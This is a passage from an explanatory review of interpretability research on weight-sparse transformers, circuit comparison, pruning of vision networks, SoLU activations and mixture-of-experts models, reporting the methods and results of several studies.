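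The commenter says this also makes it unnecessary to fix LayerNorm's divisors. However, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on a particular input, so the commenter's team limits it to choosing one subset for a whole batch of text. The idea comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published research of this kind in 2026 and describes the goal as a small set of simple, "mechanistically faithful" subcomponents.

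### Comparing circuits between models

Gao and colleagues hope that small sparse models will reveal circuits that larger dense models also use. Testing this requires a reliable way to compare circuits, but Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the result can depend on the method of comparison. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. One model was dense, and the others had between 25% and 90% of their weights set to zero. They generated the proofs from fixed rules and randomised the names and irrelevant premises, so they knew which rules each task required.

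The researchers found little overlap between the circuits in the dense and 75% sparse models when they compared groups of connections. In some cases, the overlap was hardly more than random selections would produce. The overlap was high for the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random.

Suppose two models each have 100 heads with equal scores. Always picking the first ten gives the same ten heads in both models, an overlap of 100%. Picking ten at random from each would give an average of one head in common. So when scores are tied, a high overlap may come from the numbering of the heads instead of a shared mechanism.

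Sheng and Fu also found evidence that circuits can be used to find parts of a model that have a specific effect. Some of their tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q. Others combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r". The circuits for combined tasks contained components that were missing from the circuits for the single rules. Removing these components from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on combined tasks but largely preserved it on the corresponding single-rule tasks. This result supports a claim about what the components do, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only correct description.

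### Testing one weight at a time

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reported a test that sets one nonzero weight to zero and checks when this changes the model's predictions across ordinary text. The rest of the model stays intact, which largely avoids the problem of LayerNorm magnifying the few nodes that survive when most of the model is removed.

For each weight, a program runs the model with and without it and keeps the positions that account for 90% of the total change in predictions. A language model reads these positions and writes short Python functions as candidate descriptions of them, usually 100 per weight. Each function takes a token and up to eight tokens on either side, and returns true or false. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, the function returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

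The program then scores each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function is true. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this restores:

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

The inverse score uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the function is false. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 100 units. If restoring it only where the function is true cuts the rise to 5, recovery is 0.95. If restoring it only where the function is false cuts the rise to 90, the inverse score is 0.10. The function therefore identifies most of the places where the weight matters.

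A weight counts as interpretable if its best function has a recovery of at least 0.75, has an inverse score of at most 0.25, and is true at no more than half of all positions. These conditions rule out vague descriptions. For example, a function that was true at a random 40% of positions would fail the first two conditions, with a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse score of about 0.6.

A function can also fit one body of text by chance, so the researchers score it on text that the language model has not seen. They repeat this on ten samples to check whether the score depends on the sample. In the sparse models, about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected consistent differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, a dense model. The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its score passes the threshold on held-out text and is reliably above a baseline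 for uninterpretable weights.

| Model | Training text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | Varied text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights tested in each sparse model have no description that passes the strictest test.

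The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12% to 31% of weights in the sparse models. This range appears to count descriptions that work on held-out text, whether or not they pass the full robust test. A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, based on a single held-out check. The stricter test lowers the rates for both kinds of model, but proportionally more for dense ones.

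Changing the language model that writes the descriptions also moved the absolute rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Weights whose removal has a larger effect were more likely to have a description, and dense models have few such weights. Part of the gap may therefore arise because each dense weight does little by itself, which makes its role hard to measure.

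Some results fit the circuits that Gao and colleagues described. In the string-closing circuit, neuron 2790 detects single quotes, and the weight from channel 205 to this neuron scored 0.98. The score is the lower of recovery and 1 minus the inverse score. Another weight in the circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. For this weight, a function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. A weight can therefore seem uninterpretable because the functions used to describe it are too limited.

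The descriptions can also show that a neuron's label is too simple. A neuron in Drori's sparse model fires on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", so it looks like a detector for speech verbs. Some of its input weights do raise its activity on speech verbs, but others lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. A description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes or how it works with other weights, so labelling weights individually does not yet explain a behaviour.

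### Small circuits in existing dense models

Sparse weight decomposition, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, is a method for finding small circuits in an existing dense model. It replaces a weight matrix W with two sparse matrices, A and B, which can reduce the number of connections by routing several inputs through one unit. For example, if three inputs all affect three outputs with a weight of 1, a dense matrix needs nine connections, while a single unit that adds the inputs and sends the total to every output needs six.

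Most matrices have no exact sparse factors, so the method looks for a good approximation with a fixed number of nonzero entries. It runs text through the model, records the inputs h that reach the matrix, and minimises:

average squared size of (hW − hAB)

The program adjusts A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeats. Using text gives priority to the inputs that the model receives in practice. A version that needs no text makes AB as close as possible to W. When the two factors together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, the version without text had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, compared with 0.415 for the version that used text. Yet the version that used text predicted better, so matching the original weights more closely did not preserve the model's behaviour better.

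In a test on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, the method needed a few thousand tokens to reach a low added loss, while alternatives that train a replacement needed roughly a million. When the replacements had almost equal loss, the method's circuits needed fewer edges on all four tasks, under both mean and zero ablation.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices was harder because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Further training brought the loss down to about that of a sparse model trained from scratch. But this training optimised next-token prediction rather than imitation of GPT-2 Small, so the loss could have fallen because the replacement learned its own ways to predict text. In that case, its circuits might not describe the original model.

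A closer check on one attention head compared its original and reconstructed attention patterns, which differed by an average KL divergence of 0.04. Removing a single unit produced a pattern with a KL divergence of 2.5 from the intact reconstruction and moved most of the attention to the first token. The researchers chose this head and unit because they interacted strongly, so the result doesn't show how accurate the method is elsewhere.

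The method chooses circuits by ranking units, which leaves less room for the problem that Drori found. A ranking of 1,000 units allows only 1,000 circuits, one for each cut-off, whereas a search over masks can choose any of 2^1000 combinations. Ranking can still miss important units, and the method's circuits have not been tested on Drori's nonsense task or with the same-gender test. Yan and colleagues also warn that their factors are not unique, since a different starting point, sample of text or number of nonzero entries can produce different units, and that the replacement can match the original model's average loss but disagree with it on some inputs.

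## Controlled comparisons: whether pruning makes vision networks easier to interpret

Yan and colleagues rewrote a finished model's matrices in terms of new units. Pruning is a simpler way to make a dense network sparse, because it deletes weights and keeps the existing neurons. If pruning alone made networks easier to understand, researchers could avoid sparse training, which takes a lot of computation. Several groups have tested this on image classifiers, but there is little evidence that pruning made the networks' decisions simpler.

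### How pruning chooses weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. This can go wrong when inputs differ in size, because a small weight on a large input may affect a neuron more than a large weight on a small input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore run some sample text through the model and score each weight by:

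score = |weight| × norm of its input

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input, which is the square root of the input's summed squares over a sample of data. If a neuron has weights of 0.2 and 0.5 whose inputs have norms of 10 and 1, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, so Wanda removes the weight of 0.5, while magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.2. Wanda also compares each weight only with others that feed the same neuron, so every neuron loses the same share of its inputs. That rule helped in language models but not in image classifiers. A language model with 7 billion parameters averaged 60.0% on seven tasks before pruning. After losing half its weights, with no retraining, it averaged 54.2% under Wanda and 46.9% under magnitude pruning.

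Frankle and Carbin (2018) introduced the lottery-ticket procedure in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a dense network, removed its smallest weights, reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and trained again with the removed weights fixed at zero. Each repeat of this cycle removed more weights. In small image classifiers, they found subnetworks with 10% to 20% of the weights, or fewer, that matched the full network's accuracy. The surviving weights' starting values mattered as well as their positions. In a digit classifier with 21% of its weights left, training reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster from the original starting values than from new random ones.

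In Gao and colleagues' sparse training, by contrast, the limit on nonzero weights applies during training, and a weight at zero can return, so training can search for a solution that needs few connections. Pruning ranks the weights of a network trained without pressure to use few connections, and retraining usually leaves the removed weights at zero. The lottery-ticket procedure resets the surviving weights to earlier values before retraining, but it still uses dense training to choose them. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, report evidence that the resulting subnetworks return to the same regions of weight space as the dense network. They conclude that the procedure could not have found these subnetworks without first training the dense network.

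### Units that match human concepts

Frankle and Bau (2019) ran an early test in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They considered whether pruning might expose a simpler underlying function, force concepts to share units, or make no difference. They pruned ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, in rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. Eight rounds leave 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, of the weights.

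They then applied network dissection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, to 2,048 units in the last group of layers. For each unit, a program takes the pixels where the unit's activity is in its top 0.5% and computes their overlap with the pixels that people have labelled with each of 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes. Frankle and Bau counted a unit as interpretable if its overlap with some concept was above 0.05, which is a lenient threshold. If a unit highlights 100 pixels and a concept covers 100 pixels, the unit passes when they share only 10, because 10 of the 190 pixels covered in total is about 0.053. But a unit fails if it responds to something recognisable that is not among the labelled concepts.

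In three networks with different starting weights, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually fell along with accuracy. The number of distinct concepts followed the same pattern, and pruning did not improve either count. (According to the abstract, the counts were stable until more than 90% of the weights had been removed, but 16.8% remaining means 83% removed.) With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units remained so, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. This fits Maene and colleagues' view that lottery-ticket retraining largely recovers the dense network's solution.

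Frankle and Bau examined units one at a time, so their test could not detect whether the connections between units had become easier to follow. They also warn that other networks, other ways of retraining, or removing whole units could give different results.

### A machine-computed score

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, by removing individual weights, whole filters or input channels. They used a score that Zimmermann and colleagues had developed to replace human judges. It uses the similarity between images to estimate how well someone who has seen examples that activate a unit strongly or weakly could predict its response to new images.

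The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which the researchers consider insignificant. But the score was also high for pruned networks that had not been retrained and were guessing almost at random. For example, someone could easily predict the responses of a colour-detecting unit even in a network that misclassifies nearly everything. The score measures whether units are predictable, so a high score doesn't show that anyone can understand the network's correct decisions.

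### Saliency maps and extracted concepts

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports the most favourable results for pruning. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and used the lottery-ticket procedure to remove up to 70% of its weights. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% before pruning. They then computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, using plain gradients and a related method, integrated gradients.

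Pruning concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels, with the best results at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients. To test whether the highlighted pixels mattered, the researchers removed them in order of importance and measured how fast accuracy fell. On this test, plain-gradient maps were best at 20% pruning, while integrated-gradient maps improved only beyond 30% and were best at 50% to 70%.

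The researchers also used CRAFT, a tool that groups image crops by the activations they produce and treats each group as a concept. For the parachute class, the unpruned network's main concepts were distinct, such as bright canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onward, canopies increasingly appeared alongside unrelated textures and water scenes. By 70%, most of the concepts were mixed or irrelevant. The integrated-gradient maps therefore scored best at the pruning levels where the concepts looked least coherent. The evidence about concepts is weak, though, because the researchers judged them by eye and for only one class.

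The saliency results have two other possible explanations. The first is that the pruned networks were trained for more rounds than the unpruned one. The second is that their accuracy may fall faster because they are more sensitive to any missing pixels, even unimportant ones. Testing the second requires removing pixels in random order too.

### Five levels and a finetuned control

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, includes controls for both problems. The main experiments use DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights with Wanda, then trained the network for two more passes through ImageNet to recover accuracy. Some models were trained on the correct labels and others to imitate the dense model's predictions (distillation). Zhang also trained an unpruned copy on the labels to separate the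 effects of finetuning from those of pruning. The table shows the models trained on labels.

| Level | Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Weights | Modularity gap (higher is more modular) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | How well they separate a class from others (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
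| Sparse-autoencoder features | The same | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | Not compared |
| Class circuits | Share of nodes (lower is simpler) | 15.0% | 0.24 points above dense, in a separate comparison | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Saliency maps | Advantage over a random order of pixels (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap is the normalised cut of shuffled copies of the network minus that of the real network. Shuffling only the remaining weights and leaving the zeros in place reduces the gap at 70% sparsity from 0.54 to 0.33. Most of the added modularity therefore comes from which weights Wanda removed rather than from the sizes of those that remain.

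Neuron scores run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The dense model scored 0.853, the finetuned but unpruned control 0.773, and the 70% pruned model 0.791. The pruned model therefore scored slightly higher than the control, although comparing it only with the dense model would suggest that pruning made the neurons less specific. In DeiT-B, a second vision transformer, pruning lowered the score relative to the finetuned control, so its effect on neurons is inconsistent.

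To test the saliency maps, Zhang removed pixels in the order each map ranked them and recorded the model's average confidence during the removal. A lower average normally indicates a better map. The average was 0.216 for the dense model and 0.084 for the 90% pruned model. When pixels were removed in random order, the averages were 0.394 and 0.093. The heavily pruned model loses confidence whichever pixels are missing, so its map is hardly better than a random order. Suwal and colleagues' networks kept their accuracy and may be less fragile, but their comparison doesn't include a random-order test to rule out the same problem.

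### Comparing circuits at equal fidelity

A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces whether the model assigns an image to a given class, such as American alligator. The model has 74,160 nodes. Most are single neurons or channels, and each attention head contributes three, one each for its query, key and value. Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes using Gao and colleagues' method of learned masks and mean ablation, with three changes that make circuits from different models easier to compare.

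The circuit has to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, because a circuit trained on labels could learn rules that the model does not have. Zhang trained circuits to assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, and they reached 92.9% accuracy on new images using 19.0% of the dense model's nodes. This is the same problem as in Drori's nonsense task.

Zhang also limits how much LayerNorm can amplify a weak signal. LayerNorm divides by the circuit's own scale or the full model's, whichever is larger. In the earlier four-channel example, it would divide by 5 instead of 0.3. Drori always used the full model's divisor, but this was unstable in Zhang's experiments. The averages that replaced removed nodes could make the activations vary much more than in the full model. Dividing by the full model's smaller scale then caused numerical overflow, and nine circuits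 ended up with no nodes.

The remaining change is to compare circuits that match their models equally well, since a circuit can be small simply because it is a poor copy. Zhang measures the match with Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a model chooses a class for 10% of the test images, a circuit that never chooses that class agrees with the model on 90% of them, but its κ is 0. For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ among the models' circuits as the target and trimmed the other circuits to the smallest size that still reached it. The targets averaged 0.69.

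| Model | Size compared with the dense circuit, in percentage points of nodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70% removed, distillation | +0.57 | +0.37 to +0.78 |
| 70% removed, labels | +0.75 | +0.50 to +1.00 |
| 90% removed, distillation | +0.84 | +0.36 to +1.31 |
| 90% removed, labels | +0.72 | +0.23 to +1.19 |

A dense circuit has about 11,100 nodes, and the pruned circuits have roughly 400 to 600 more. In a separate comparison with the finetuned control, finetuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged circuits by 2.12 points. Pruning also did not make the circuits of different classes more distinct. In the dense model, 2.66% of nodes appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits, compared with 2.82% to 3.11% in the pruned models.

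The evidence that pruning does not shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Replacing the activations of a random 10% of nodes with their averages left the dense model with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models with about half of theirs, and the 90%-pruned models with 1% or 2%. Pruned circuits might therefore need extra nodes just to withstand the ablation. When Zhang replaced the removed nodes' activations with those from other images, the distilled 70% model's circuits were still larger than the dense model's, but the 90% model's were not clearly different. Without the limit on LayerNorm, the pruned circuits looked smaller, by 0.18 points at 70% and 2.32 points at 90%, but both intervals included zero. None of the alternative settings clearly reduced circuit size.

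The 15% figure also depends on the method. Training the masks with a stronger size penalty gave dense circuits that were equally faithful but about 7 points smaller. The intervals cover variation between classes but not between repeated finetuning or extraction runs.

### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

Counted in weights, the pruned circuits look far simpler, with about three times fewer at 70% sparsity and nine times fewer at 90%. The following calculation shows where the reduction comes from:

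| Model | Weights left per 100 | Share of these in a class circuit | Circuit weights per 100 original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 22.8% | 22.8 |
| 70% removed | 30 | 24.2% | 7.3 |
| 90% removed | 10 | 24.9% | 2.5 |

The circuits have fewer weights because pruning removed weights throughout the network, and they contain a slightly larger share of those that remain. Zhang treats nodes as the units a reader has to interpret, and there are as many nodes as before. Tracing the connections would take less work, but still far too much. The linear layers of the transformer blocks have 84.9 million weights, so a class circuit in the 90% model would have roughly two million.

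### Restoring the deleted weights

Zhang also tested whether the circuits contain the weights that each class depends on. The first step was to prune 70% of the dense model's weights without retraining, which badly hurt performance on some classes. Then, for one class at a time, Zhang restored deleted weights between nodes in that class's dense circuit and measured how much of the correct class's lost log-probability returned.

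Restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda, summed over classes, and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning with Wanda and returned to 92% after restoring about 4% of the total weights. In a stricter control, Zhang chose weights outside the circuit with the same distribution across layers and pruning scores. Restoring these undid 8% of Wanda's damage, compared with 94% for weights inside the circuit.

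The masks therefore locate weights that matter to a class in the intact model, which is better evidence than showing only that a circuit still works when the rest of the model is ablated. But Zhang ran this test only on the dense model's circuits, not on the pruned models'. Locating the weights that matter for alligators also does not explain how the model recognises one.

The size of a class's dense circuit was also related to the accuracy the class lost in models pruned to 90% and retrained. The rank correlation was 0.39 for Wanda and 0.42 for magnitude pruning.

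### Why sparse-trained language models gave a different result

Gao and colleagues' sparse models had circuits with about a sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models. Zhang's experiments differ from theirs in several ways at once:

| Difference | Sparse-trained language models | Pruned vision transformers | Has any study isolated its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When weights become zero | During training | After training | No |
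| Nonzero weights | As few as 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10 or 1 in 10 | Only within each method |
| Unit of circuit size | Edges | Nodes | Partly |
| Task | Choosing between two continuations of code | Recognising one of 1,000 classes | No |
| Extraction | Correct answers, with no limit on LayerNorm | The model's own decisions, with a limit on LayerNorm | Only within each setting |

Zhang favours the explanation that a network trained with few connections can organise its computation around that limit, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Frankle and Bau's finding that most interpretable units survived pruning fits this idea. But Yan and colleagues obtained circuits with fewer edges from an existing dense model, so sparse training from the start isn't the only way to get them. Because their method creates new units, the choice of units may matter as much as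 when sparsity is imposed.

The effect of the amount of sparsity is hard to separate from the effect of when it is imposed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training with fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits, whereas in Zhang's, raising sparsity from 70% to 90% did not. Perhaps circuits shrink only at sparsities far above 90%. But pruning to 90% already lowered DeiT-III's accuracy by about 20 points, so a network pruned until only 1 weight in 1,000 remained would probably be too inaccurate for a useful comparison.

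The unit of measurement explains part of the contrast, because Zhang's circuits also shrink severalfold when measured in weights. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Drori's sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks even when measured in nodes. But LayerNorm could amplify weak signals in those circuits, and nobody has yet shown that the advantage in nodes remains under Zhang's controls.

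The tasks could matter too. Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit needs only 12 nodes, but recognising an alligator from many angles and against many backgrounds may require thousands, however the network is trained. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch, which would keep the architecture and task fixed. If its circuits, extracted by the same method, had fewer nodes than those of a network pruned to the same sparsity, the likely cause would be that its weights were sparse from the start of training.

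## Architectures designed so that their parts can be read

Pruning and sparse training change which weights a network has. A designer can also change the parts themselves, for example by making neurons compete, splitting a layer into many small experts, or forcing every prediction through a list of named concepts. Such a design can make one part of the network easier to read, but training may move whatever doesn't fit there into another part, so a test of the design has to cover the whole network.

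### An activation function that makes neurons compete

In most transformers, an MLP neuron applies its activation function to its own total and ignores the other neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced this function with one that depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals for all the neurons in the layer. The softmax turns the list into shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger totals, and each total is multiplied by its share. Four neurons are enough to show the effect:

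| Totals | Shares | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |

In the first row, the large totals reduce the small ones almost to zero. The lists in the other two rows both start with a length (the square root of the summed squares) of 4, but SoLU reduces these lengths to 3.8 and 1. A feature that has its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. During training, this favours lining features up with neurons.

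SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm straight after it removed this drop in performance. With the LayerNorm, models from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure interpretability, members of the team examined 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 pieces of text where it fired strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable. In the 64-layer model the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 examined from each version, which could be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may have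 more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the usual activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU accounted for only part of the gain.

The one-layer model allowed a better check because, apart from complications due to LayerNorm, each of its MLP neurons has a simple additive effect on the scores for the next token. One neuron fired on text in base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights raised the scores of tokens that look like random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words, as expected of a neuron that detects base64.

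### Features that LayerNorm restores

The LayerNorm that restored performance also weakens the argument for SoLU. It removes differences in overall size, so it turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1). If SoLU shrinks a whole pattern tenfold, LayerNorm can restore it, unless a strongly active neuron keeps the overall size large. (Drori found a similar amplification in pruned circuits.) Elhage and colleagues point out that dividing by the sum in the softmax doesn't affect the finished model's answers. Multiplying each total by its exponential, without the division, would give the same output after LayerNorm, although the activations before it would look different.

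The researchers suspect that SoLU models have two kinds of feature. Some have their own neurons and dominate when present. Others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no feature of the first kind is active. To look for the second kind, one of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, especially where the neuron was only weakly active. The check was not blind, but the difference was large.

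Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could miss these features and think they understood the whole layer. The team still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand early-layer neurons that they had failed to understand in ordinary models. They later became more pessimistic about their rating method, since a neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to several others when it fires weakly.

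### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and runs only the best few:

output = sum over the chosen experts of (routing weight × expert's output)

Mixtures of experts, which most developers use to save computation, might also reduce superposition, because two features handled by different experts need not share neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* tests this in toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, either kept together or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each unit had to represent fewer features. But part of this gain in clarity came from representing less overall. The undivided model stored more features in total and reconstructed its input more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

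Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they found the neuron whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on that neuron alone. They repeated the test with groups of up to 64 neurons. If a concept is spread across many neurons, one neuron should do much worse than 64. A single neuron was often nearly as good as the larger groups in the mixture-of-experts models, but usually not in the dense ones. OLMoE, a mixture that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Individual neurons also corresponded more closely to single concepts in models that ran a smaller share of their experts.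 Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, scored better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%.

The test favours mixtures in two ways. Herbst and his colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron would respond to both closing brackets and verbs. In a dense model, its responses to verbs count as errors when it is scored as a bracket detector. In a mixture, the router may never send verbs to that expert, so the neuron looks like a pure bracket detector. This separation also holds when the model runs normally, but an explanation of the neuron then has to include the router. The researchers also reported the best result from any expert in any layer, and a mixture has many more candidates than a dense model with one MLP per layer.

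Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each expert, a language model read 20 passages where that expert contributed most and wrote a one-sentence description. A second run of the model used the description to pick out 10 of the expert's passages from a set that also held 10 unrelated ones. Most experts scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The labels tended to describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology.

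The researchers tested whether the labels matched what experts do by writing 20 new sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so this mainly shows that the router chose the expert. The router left the expert out in 80% of the sentences written for other experts, which is clearer evidence that the labels fit. The researchers don't claim that experts have only one meaning.

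### Single experts or paths through them

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, reach a different conclusion about the same kind of model. They argue that single experts respond to unrelated things, and that meaning lies in the sequence of experts a token passes through. For example, they followed 500 colons through 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list or statement, and colons in clock times took visibly different paths.

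Ye and colleagues' method relies on the router being linear. The router multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, so it can respond only to certain directions. The method splits the stream into the part in those directions, called control, and the rest, called content. The split is exact and needs no training. Across six models, control predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Content predicted the next layer's expert roughly 65% to 75% of the time. The experts in one layer therefore seem to turn content into the signal that the next layer's router uses.

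In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, they grouped about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish by path, meaning the sequence of top experts across nine middle layers. Tokens on the same path often had related meanings in different languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. But with 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹ possible paths, or about 35 trillion. Even if only a tiny fraction occur, there are far more paths to label than experts.

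A comparison of clustering methods also shows that being able to label a cluster establishes little. The researchers clustered tokens using control, content or the whole stream, and an automated judge found at least 95% of the clusters interpretable each time. The content clusters were easy to label because they mostly repeated one token, with an average of 1.1 different tokens in a sample of 10. The control clusters averaged 4.3, so they grouped different words that play a similar role.

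The two studies may be compatible. Herbst and his colleagues wrote labels from the passages where an expert contributed most, and such a label can fit those passages but miss the expert's weaker uses. Similarly, SoLU neurons can look easy to interpret only when they fire strongly. Ye and his colleagues looked at all the tokens that shared a top expert, however much that expert contributed.

### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

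If ordinary experts are too broad, a designer can use far more of them. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, trained language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so they build each expert from two halves. In one version, the first half is one of 512 possible input layers and the second is one of 512 output layers:

expert (i, j) = output layer j applied to σ(input layer i)

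Here σ is the activation function. The layer has 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts but stores only 1,024 input and output layers. The router picks input and output layers independently and runs every combination of its choices. If it picks input layers 3 and 8 and output layers 7 and 9, it runs experts (3, 7), (3, 9), (8, 7) and (8, 9), and cannot run only (3, 7) and (8, 9). Each expert shares either its input or its output layer, and so the weights in it, with 1,022 others, so a person cannot study it in isolation from them.

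Monet's developers describe it as competitive with dense models. Its two versions split experts differently. The better version's average scores on eight benchmarks were 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below those of slightly smaller dense models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below with five examples.

The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from removing experts. In a version trained on code, the researchers removed experts whose routing scores favoured one programming language, then asked the model to write programs:

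| Language removed | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

Each score is the share of problems solved by at least one of 100 attempts. Performance always fell much more in the target language than in the others, which is good evidence of functional specialisation. In another test, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, with no change in average benchmark scores.

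The comparison between Monet and other models is less even. When Park and colleagues removed knowledge of school and university subjects, a dense model suffered more damage outside the target subject than Monet did. But they also removed a larger share of the dense model, because their rule assigned an average of 6% of its neurons to each subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. No expert in OLMoE met the rule, so they had to use a different one for that model.

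Removing a group of experts shows that the group matters for Python, but not that a person can understand any one expert in it. As evidence that individual experts can be understood, the paper gives selected examples, some of which fit their labels poorly. Of the ten tokens listed for an expert labelled "Bay Areas", seven are the word "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities. The researchers also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. Its descriptions of one that fires on the word "cartilage" included a thin, transparent membrane that covers an organ. This would mislead anyone who hadn't seen the examples.

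### Experts that write to separate channels

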